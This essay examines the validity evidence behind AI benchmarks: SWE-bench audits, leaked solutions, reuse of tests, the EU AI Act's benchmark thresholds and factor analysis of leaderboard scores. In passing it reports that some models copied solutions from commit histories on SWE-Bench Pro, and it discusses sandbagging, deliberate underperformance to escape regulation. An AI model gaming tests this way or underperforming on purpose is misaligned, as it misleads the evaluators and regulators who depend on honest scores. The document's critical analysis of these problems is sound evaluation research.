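Evidence about consequences covers what happens when people act on the scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a 70% coding score in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. Finding out whether such decisions turn out well would require following firms that bought a model because of its score and comparing them with firms that chose another way. Under the Standards, a bad outcome counts against the interpretation of a score only if it traces back to a fault in the test. The director's team struggling would count if the cause was that the benchmark left out half the job, but not if it was that staff resented the change.

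### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed how much of this evidence the creators of language model benchmarks supply. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They used a small language model to cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

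One reviewer coded each paper, and a second reviewed 46 of them independently. Their agreement, averaged over 30 questions, was a Brennan–Prediger kappa of .524. For a single question, the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}$$

where $p$ is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree and $q$ is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 means they agree as often as if they had picked answers at random, and 1 means they always agree. On a yes-or-no question, .524 corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers, and on a question with four options, about 64%. This is moderate agreement, and another team of experts could easily have arrived at percentages several points away from the published ones.

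Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The reviewers counted even authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the other 84.0% have to work out for themselves whether a lead could be due to chance. That calculation is often unreliable, because the usual formulas assume a random sample of items and only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling.

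Most papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no definition that most researchers accept. Bean and colleagues at one point give 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, but it covers only those with a definition. The share of all benchmarks is about 37%.

A review of papers can't show how good the tests are. Authors may check every answer without reporting it, or discuss validity at length and still publish an answer key that is one-tenth wrong. A benchmark is therefore not necessarily invalid because its paper was among the 46.6% that offered no evidence. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the best-known ones.

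A paper also can't include evidence that appears after it is published. Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. But they cite work done after the paper that introduced GSM8K, in which models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original ones had leaked.

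### How evidence lapses

Evidence about a test doesn't expire on a fixed date. The American test publisher PAR explains in *When should a test be updated or revised?* (2021) that there are no absolute rules for when to revise a test, and cites the Standards, which call for revision when new research data or significant changes in the domain appear. For AI benchmarks, the evidence usually expires because of leaked items, errors in the answer key, scores near the maximum, a new version of the test, or a change in the configuration.

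A leak breaks the condition that test items be independent of the model. Ganhotra reports that Riddell, Ni and Cohan studied two popular sets of short programming problems in 2024 and found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of the gap may be due to difficulty, since common problems tend to be easier and also appear more often in training data. A leak doesn't affect the results in the history for models whose training ended before the questions went online.

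Errors in an answer key are different because most of them were there from the start. Finding them doesn't change anyone's old score, but it changes what the score is evidence for. (Some errors do appear later. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" eventually becomes wrong.)

The same errors also distort comparisons more as models improve. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 items reject every correct answer. One model solves 40% of the sound items and another solves 50%, so they score 36% and 45%, and the better model is still clearly ahead. Later, a model solves every sound item and scores 90%. If a rival then scores 94%, it must have passed at least 20 faulty items. It may have guessed which incorrect answers the key accepts, but it may also have seen the key, so a score above 90% could be a bad sign.

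A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best methods, as has happened with MNIST. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that *RealToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark of toxic language, could no longer separate several versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used after 2024. Saturation mainly makes a benchmark less useful for comparing models. A score of 99% is still excellent evidence that a model can do the tasks if the items are sound and haven't leaked.

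A new version or configuration of a test can change scores a great deal even when the model stays the same. SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench, the coding benchmark on which SWE-Bench Pro is based. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the cleaned-up ones. The subset had a larger share of easy tasks, but GPT-4o also did better among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the cleaning had removed impossible tasks.

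The surrounding software, or scaffold, can have an even larger effect. On a smaller version of the benchmark, OpenAI notes, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified compares all sorts of systems, so SWE-bench also runs a "Bash Only" ranking meant to compare the language models themselves. The research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group re-tested key models and that its default graph now leaves out every score from before the upgrade. Leaving those scores out is right, because a graph that mixed old and new scores would show progress that came partly from Epoch's own software.

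### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

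OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench's tasks to track how well its models could act autonomously, as part of its framework for dangerous capabilities. But some of the tasks looked impossible, so the benchmark underestimated the models. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and discarded any task in which even one developer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of them. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, along with the developers' labels. It also warned that models had probably seen the tasks during training.

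Few benchmarks start out with better evidence about their content than SWE-bench Verified. In June 2025, Brand and Denain still thought its error rate was fairly low (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

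On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and leaked solutions as the reasons.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task is to get a program to read Python's type hints, but the tests fail any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover two others as well.

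OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate applies to the 138 tasks it audited and not to the whole benchmark. The audit found errors in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. The 16.4% is already well above the estimate from Brand and Denain, who examined fewer tasks. Both estimates depend on judgments about how much a model should be able to infer from a vague bug report, but OpenAI's larger review is the better evidence.

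To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could recite details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's model reproduced parts of the description and the fix word for word. Recitation shows that a model has seen a task, but not that it would have failed the task without having seen it. One of GPT-5.2's solutions provides more direct evidence. The tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but doesn't publish how much more likely, or what share of the tasks each model could recite.

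In August 2024 the benchmark supported comparisons between models well. If GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks and another model solved 20% with the same scaffold, GPT-4o was very probably better at fixing well-described bugs in these 12 projects. The faulty tasks hardly affected the comparison, because both models would have failed most of them, but they did make the score underestimate ability. If GPT-4o failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved about 40% of the rest.

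By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A model that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%, so there was little room for honest improvement. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain. This doesn't prove that memory produced the gain, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks in the same way. But a lead of two or three points no longer supported any claim about which top model was the better programmer.

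OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real-world software development. This seems right for small gains near the top, but 82 faulty tasks can't explain the rise from 33% to 81%, a gain of nearly 240 tasks. Leaks could explain part of that rise, but the 2024 models had probably seen many of the tasks too, and nobody has published the figures needed to tell how large that part is.

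The benchmark also still supports a narrower claim about ability. Brand and Denain wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium problems in Python projects on their own. After OpenAI's findings, that claim should be limited to well-known Python projects that the model has probably seen. The benchmark never supported the claim that a model could do a software engineer's job. Nearly half of its tasks come from a single project, 87% are bug fixes, and developers estimated that 91% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

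### A specimen history: SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built with longer and more realistic tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. CAIS tests all models on it with a uniform setup.

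OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate review, with five engineers per task, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI also reports that the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

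The table gives a validation history for SWE-Bench Pro based on OpenAI's two reports and on findings that The Decoder and Ganhotra describe. "Empty" means that none of these sources provides evidence of that kind. All the entries concern one use of the benchmark, comparing leading models.

| Source of evidence | Date | Version, models and conditions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: quality of tasks | July 2026 | 731 public tasks, reviewed by AI agents and engineers | 200 to 249 tasks broken (OpenAI) |
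| Content: coverage of software work | Empty | | |
| Response processes: memory | February 2026 | OpenAI's leak test | Some leaks, but no model recited a complete solution (OpenAI) |
| Response processes: memory | 2026 | Anthropic's checks for the release of Claude Opus 4.7 | Signs of memorisation on a subset of problems (Ganhotra) |
| Response processes: copying | By July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's tests of several models | Some models copied solutions from commit histories (The Decoder) |
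| Internal structure | Empty | | |
| Relations to other variables | Empty | | |
| Consequences | Empty | | |

The filled entries mostly weaken claims based on exact scores. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. Some of the broken tasks are too lenient and accept incomplete work, so a model could pass those without knowing anything it shouldn't. The others, about 170 by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers', have tests that are too strict or instructions that omit requirements or mislead. A model that passed every task except these would pass 551 to 561. The top model therefore passed at least 26 tasks that OpenAI considers unfair. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too severe.

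Outsiders can't tell which, because, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. With the verdicts and each model's task-by-task results, anyone could calculate that second score in minutes.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that researchers routinely publish item-level results, along with each item's content, the exact input the model received, its response and its configuration. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

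Item-level results would help most with two parts of the table, task quality and internal structure. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the test usually do better than models that do badly. If the ten best models fail an item and the ten worst pass it, the answer key is probably wrong, and an engineer should check it. For internal structure, a factor analysis requires every model's result on every item, and a good number of models. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models for each dataset, and 11 is far too few, especially when several are versions of the same model.

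Publishing the items makes leaks more likely, though the paper describes this problem as manageable. One compromise would be to publish only whether each model passed each numbered item. This would be enough to compute a corrected score or run a factor analysis, but checking whether a model had copied its solution would require the full response.

Item-level data from SWE-Bench Pro can't fill the entries for relations to other variables or for consequences, because both need information from outside the test. A software company could collect evidence on relations to other variables itself. It could take 100 bugs that its engineers fixed last month in private code, give the unfixed versions to several configurations on the leaderboard, and check whether those with higher public scores also fix more of its bugs.

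## How far a test's original purpose limits later claims

Researchers use SWE-Bench Pro to compare leading models. A software company that uses its public scores to decide which model to buy is putting them to a new use. If the company didn't check the scores against its own bugs, it would be assuming that a test good for comparing models is also good for choosing one to buy.

A simple argument against doing that relies on a test's design purpose, which is the use, population and conditions its builders had in mind.

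1. The builders chose the items and the scoring rule to suit one use.
2. Researchers gathered most of the evidence about the test for that same use.
3. A new use depends on further assumptions that nobody has tested.

As a rough rule, claims based on a benchmark score should stay within the test's original use until someone supplies new evidence. This rule is too strict about some new uses and too lenient about the original one.

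### What changes when the use changes

AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators, shows how much a test's purpose can shape its questions. A question writer who wants contestants to find the area of a triangle by hand might choose sides of 13, 14 and 15, which give an area of exactly 84. The same method works for sides of 1,327, 1,418 and 1,533, but contestants would have to take the square root of a twelve-digit number. Neat numbers suit a school contest because arithmetic slips would otherwise hide who understands the geometry.

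A surveyor's measurements are rarely so neat, and Bean and colleagues note that language models struggle with larger numbers. Someone who takes a high AIME score to mean "good at mathematics" and gives the model a page of survey data may get the right method and the wrong area. (A model that can run code would probably avoid this.)

AIME's scoring rule suits its purpose too. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a machine can mark thousands of papers without anyone reading the working. This also makes AIME convenient as a benchmark, but because only the final answer is marked, a high score is weak evidence that the model's proofs are sound.

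The evidence about a test tends to cover its original purpose, because people check what they plan to rely on. The people who examined SWE-Bench Pro looked for broken tasks and leaked solutions, since either can distort a ranking. They did not examine whether a high-scoring model saves a company money.

A new use can also require assumptions that the old one did not. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) describes how this happened with ImageNet and GLUE, which researchers came to treat as measures of general ability in vision and language. GLUE, released in 2018, combines nine tests on English sentences, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. Its builders drew largely on datasets that other researchers had made for separate purposes.

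A test of judging film reviews needs a fair sample of film reviews. If it is one of nine tests meant to measure general language understanding, judging film reviews also has to belong among the skills tested, and the other eight tests have to cover the rest of language understanding. Nobody drew the nine from a list of everything that understanding language involves, and it's hard to see who could write that list.

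The paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. At the end he goes through a door marked "Everything Else" and comes out into the open air. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in a benchmark presented as general. Somebody has to choose what goes into any finite collection, and calling it general makes it harder to notice what they left out.

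This is a good objection to reading an ImageNet score as a measure of vision in general. It is weaker against the claim that models with higher ImageNet scores usually do better on other image tasks, but only because researchers later tested that claim.

### The Binet-Simon scale

An older example from psychology did much more harm. In 1904 the French government set up a commission on the schooling of children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon built a scale to identify these children and published it in 1905. Its 30 short tests ranged from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words.

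Binet and Simon stated the purpose of their scale in the paper that introduced it, *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*. They wrote that they would study only the child's present condition and would not try to tell whether a deficiency was acquired or present from birth.

The American psychologists Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman soon treated scores on the Binet-Simon scale largely as measures of inherited intelligence, although the scale could not show whether intelligence was inherited. Goddard brought the scale to the United States, and Terman published a widely used revision in 1916. Terman hoped that testing would help to stop people with very low scores from having children.

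Binet and Simon wanted to identify children who needed help in school, so the reason for a low score hardly mattered as long as low scorers really did struggle in class. A child who scored low after missing two years of school still needed help. Goddard and Terman treated the scores as evidence of innate intelligence, so they needed to rule out poor schooling, illness and an unfamiliar language as causes of a low score. A single score from the scale can't do that, however carefully the examiner gives the test.

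### Objections to the argument

A designer's intention is not evidence about what a score means. Binet and Simon denied that their scale measured inborn intelligence, but the later reading would still have been wrong if they had claimed that it did, because the child who had missed two years of school would have scored just as low.

Judging claims by a test's intended purpose would also permit too much, since a score could then support very broad claims simply because the test's builders wanted it to. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and ImageNet's creators spoke of mapping the whole world of objects. Raji and colleagues document that both sets of designers claimed generality.

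Suppose two teams write the same 200 algebra exercises, one to rank models and the other to choose a tutor. Until somebody gathers evidence about either test, a score on one supports the same claims as a score on the other. Those claims depend on the items, the scoring rule and the evidence, and the builders' purpose is a useful clue to all three. For example, someone who knows that AIME's setters wrote for people without calculators has reason to check the size of the numbers in the problems.

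Some instruments have properly moved to a new use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for this in drug development. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is going on in the body, such as the level of a protein in urine. The FDA qualifies a biomarker only for a stated "context of use", which specifies the type of biomarker and how drug developers may use it.

In 2008 the FDA accepted a group of urinary proteins as signs of kidney damage in rats, for use in animal safety studies. This did not cover their use in people, since a protein that gives early warning in a rat might give a late or confusing one in a human. Researchers therefore ran studies in people, and in 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six urinary markers, several of them from the earlier group, for detecting kidney damage in early trials on healthy volunteers. Developers are to use the panel alongside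 the standard kidney tests, and the qualification does not cover diagnosing hospital patients.

Restricting the markers to rats would have wasted a useful test. The results in rats gave the researchers good reason to run the human studies, and the new evidence focused on the change of species.

Salaudeen and colleagues give a more practical reason to allow reuse in AI. Nobody can build a tailored evaluation for every claim, so people will have to get what they can from existing tests. Reuse is already common, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in the Bean review took at least some of their items from earlier ones.

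A more serious fault is that the argument accepts any claim within the test's original use, as though there were always evidence for that use. Nearly half of the papers in the Bean review presented none. If nobody has checked whether a new "harmlessness" benchmark measures harmlessness, a high score on it doesn't support the claim that a model is harmless, even though its builders designed it for that purpose.

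### A default and a burden of proof

By default, a score supports claims about the uses for which somebody has checked the test. These often include the original use, but nobody has checked some tests for any use. The burden of proof is on anyone who wants to make a different claim, not on their critics. They must say what has changed, and then either test whether the change matters or give a good reason to think it doesn't.

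Suppose the university's linear algebra test has helped one lecturer choose a model for drafting answer keys. A colleague who teaches the same course from the same book can rely on the result with almost no further checking. For a colleague who teaches statistics, it would be sensible to try the model on 50 or 100 statistics exercises first. The result is little help to a colleague who wants the model to mark students' work, because marking involves finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning, which this model does badly.

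Banning all new uses of existing benchmarks could make matters worse, because people who needed an answer would build new benchmarks with no validation history instead of using old ones whose faults are known.

The opposite mistake is to discard a test because it fails at its stated purpose. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and some developers present its score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues compare three claims that someone might base on that score. The narrowest is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. A broader claim is not limited to multiple-choice questions and covers specialised scientific fields in general. The broadest is that the model has general reasoning abilities that carry over to areas beyond current human specialisation.

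The narrowest claim has considerable support. Experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialist knowledge. The writers may have neglected some subfields, and the paper that introduced GPQA did not compare its scores with those from other multiple-choice science tests. But the supporting evidence would still hold if GPQA turned out to be a poor measure of general reasoning. A textbook publisher could still treat a high score as a reason to try using the model to check the answers to its chemistry quizzes.

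A modest-sounding claim can be less well supported than a more ambitious one. An AIME score, for example, is better evidence that a model is good at mathematical reasoning than that it is good at arithmetic, because the setters took out the hard arithmetic.

### From ranking models to regulating them

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, follow progress and find weaknesses. The European Union's AI Act instead uses them to help decide which models fall under stricter rules.

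According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

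The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The criteria also include benchmarks and evaluations, as Vanschoren (2025) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*.

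The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) lists the Commission's powers: to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

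According to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, benchmarks and thresholds used this way "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A high place on a leaderboard doesn't show that a benchmark predicts any of these, so that has to be tested separately.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest testing each model on a set of existing benchmarks, such as GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), HumanEval (short programming problems) and part of SWE-bench Verified. They would combine the results into one weighted score, and a model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its score reached a threshold based on a reference model, which is GPT-4o in their worked example. They wrote the study for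 the Commission's research centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

In support of the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues say that rankings of machine learning methods have repeatedly carried over from one benchmark to another, citing Salaudeen and Hardt's work with ImageNot. That evidence comes from the original use of benchmarks and from image classifiers.

Even so, it is relevant to the new use, because the legal definition compares a model with others. Asking whether a model is at least as capable as GPT-4o is close to asking how the two rank. But Zhang and colleagues found that different benchmarks often rank the same language models in different orders. Combining several benchmarks should help, though models close to the threshold could still fall on either side of it.

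The reference model and the new model also have to be tested with the same surrounding software. Suppose the reference model scores 60 and a new model scores 57, and better software would raise each score by five points. If a regulator tests both with the better software, they score 65 and 62, and the new model stays below the threshold. But if the regulator compares the new model's 62 with the old figure of 60, it will classify the new model as high-impact because of its software. On a leaderboard, this mistake might move a model up one place. In regulation, Vanschoren warns, labels that are too broad could burden smaller companies needlessly, and labels that are too narrow could leave real dangers unaddressed. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a detailed standard procedure for running the tests, which would prevent this mistake.

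Regulation poses a harder problem because it reverses the incentives. Developers want to do well on leaderboards, so readers can usually assume that they got the best results they could from their models. A company that hopes to avoid the stricter rules has a reason to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against it. Years of leaderboard results don't help us judge how common sandbagging would be under regulation, because nobody had much reason to do it on a leaderboard.

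The benchmarks may not last long either. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified the year after the proposal came out. Hobbhahn and colleagues had expected such changes, and recommend reviewing the benchmarks, threshold and procedure every six months.

The inference from capability to risk is the weakest step. Vanschoren points out that a model with unremarkable scores on general benchmarks might still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that such benchmarks often don't measure harmful behaviour directly. Hobbhahn and colleagues limit their proposal to identifying high-impact capabilities, and leave open whether it is suitable for classifying systemic risk. Vanschoren would add safety benchmarks as a second trigger for the systemic-risk label, and keep the most expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. However, safety benchmarks are less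 mature than capability benchmarks, so regulators would be relying on tests with even shorter validation histories.

This gap matters less in law than it might seem to. Article 51 makes high-impact capabilities enough for the label, and the recital simply asserts that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The legislators decided that very capable models deserve closer scrutiny, and a benchmark can help identify those models without showing that any of them is dangerous. The Commission could therefore apply the label correctly to a model that never harms anyone. But the scores would not support a newspaper's claim that the label proves a model is dangerous, or a company's claim that its model is safe because it scored below the threshold.

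The Commission's new powers could help fill the gap. Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible, such as what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. The Commission could also check the recital's requirement directly by running the capability benchmarks on 30 models, having security experts measure how much each model helps with a simulated cyberattack, and seeing how well the benchmark scores predict the experts' results. If the scores predict those results poorly, Article 51 allows the Commission to supplement the benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

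## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for the European Union would combine several benchmarks into one weighted score. That score is a sensible summary only if models rank in mostly the same order on each benchmark, as they do in most collections of results. Models that do well on a science exam also tend to do well at coding, following instructions and reading long documents. Although this pattern makes it easy to tell which models are strong overall, it obscures what any one benchmark measures.

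Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He suggested that a single general intelligence influenced all the scores, and factor analysis grew out of this idea.

| Model | Algebra | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 65 |
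| D | 80 | 70 | 55 |

C and D beat A and B on everything. Algebra and law scores correlate 0.80, and coding correlates 0.85 with each of them. Factor analysis accounts for these correlations by splitting every score into two parts:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The term $g_i$ is the model's position on an unobserved factor, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to the test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to the factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.89 for algebra, 0.89 for law and 0.95 for coding reproduce all three correlations. The squared loadings show that the factor accounts for about 80% of the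 variation in algebra, 80% in law and 90% in coding. A factor that accounts for much of the variation shared by many tests is called a general factor.

The perfect fit is not evidence for a single factor, because three loadings only had to match three correlations. Twelve tests have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so one factor can easily fail to fit them. When it does, researchers add a second or a third. How many to keep is partly a choice. One common rule, parallel analysis, is to generate random datasets with the same number of models and tests as the real data. Researchers then keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor does in 95% of the random datasets.

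The best-known early study of correlated test scores in language models is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They took 591 models and 12 tests from a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. According to Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they first tried to sort the tests into abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The data instead fit a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

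Studies of other samples found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three. A later study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks, which used a more lenient rule for keeping factors, found eight.

### Agreement is not enough

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a test needs discriminant evidence as well as convergent evidence. They proposed measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

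Suppose 50 models are tested on law and mathematics, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. The two law tests correlate 0.80, but multiple-choice law correlates 0.85 with multiple-choice mathematics and 0.79 with written mathematics. Sharing a format raises the correlation more than sharing a subject does, so the 0.80 is weak evidence that both law tests measure legal skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's comparison to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models more alike than benchmarks of different concepts.

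*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks on the leaderboard it studied. If a company announces that its new legal benchmark correlates 0.80 with an established one, that is almost no evidence that the benchmark measures legal ability, because the average pair on that leaderboard correlates about as strongly.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

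Zhu examined this problem for "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work and multi-step tasks with tools, using data from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The analysis covered 12 benchmarks and included the 421 of 548 configurations that had enough scores. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, where judges compare models' work on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, where models carry out tasks on a command line; τ²-Bench, where a model uses tools while talking to a simulated customer; and τ³-Banking, which is similar but involves banking procedures. The main results cover only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

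Zhu fixed four hypotheses, the second of them in two parts, before collecting the data. (By the file timestamps, the plan was 59 minutes older than the data.)

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | Supported |
| 2a. That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, more than of any other factor | 50.5%, the highest | Supported |
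| 2b. Removing the date trend weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after the date trend is gone | It keeps only one factor | Failed |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037, interval 0.019 to 0.055 | Supported with linear models |

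Hypothesis 2b missed its threshold by a tenth of a point, but the near miss is not very informative. The 95% interval for the drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data barely constrain it. (Zhu calculated the shares from a solution with three factors, since a lone factor would have 100% of the shared variation by definition.)

The third hypothesis failed more clearly. In the unadjusted scores, the first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for only 0.91 of a benchmark's worth, below the threshold of 1.57 set by random data. After Zhu removed the date trend, again only one factor passed this test.

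Zhu also forced the analysis to produce three factors, and all four economic benchmarks then had their highest loadings on the same one. Naming that factor "economic work" would be a mistake, because a test of hard command-line tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding also loaded on it, at 0.82. A test of broad knowledge loaded at 0.69, higher than two of the four economic benchmarks.

For the fourth hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One prediction used a capability index, a single number per model that summarises its results on many benchmarks, which here was simply the average of the eleven. The other used three factors extracted from the same eleven. To keep the comparison fair, Zhu split the models into five groups, and each group's scores played no part in building the predictions for it. The gain is the difference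 in average squared error:

$$\Delta\text{MSE} = \text{MSE}_{\text{one index}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{three factors}}$$

A gain of 0.037 is small, because the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The index alone explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Three of the four benchmarks improved clearly, while the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

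These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. With two methods based on decision trees, which predict by splitting the models into groups, three factors did worse than one index, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu trusts the linear results more because the linear methods predicted best. That preference is reasonable with only 96 configurations, but the plan had not specified a method, so the gain is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

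The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the gain is not specific to economic benchmarks. Whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to help predict it. Hiding all four at once would have better tested whether they contain something the academic benchmarks lack, but Zhu did not do this.

The two main results are compatible because parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it accounts for a good deal of the shared variation, whereas a little extra structure is enough to improve a prediction. Also, not finding an economic factor in a sample of 96 configurations is weak evidence that none exists.

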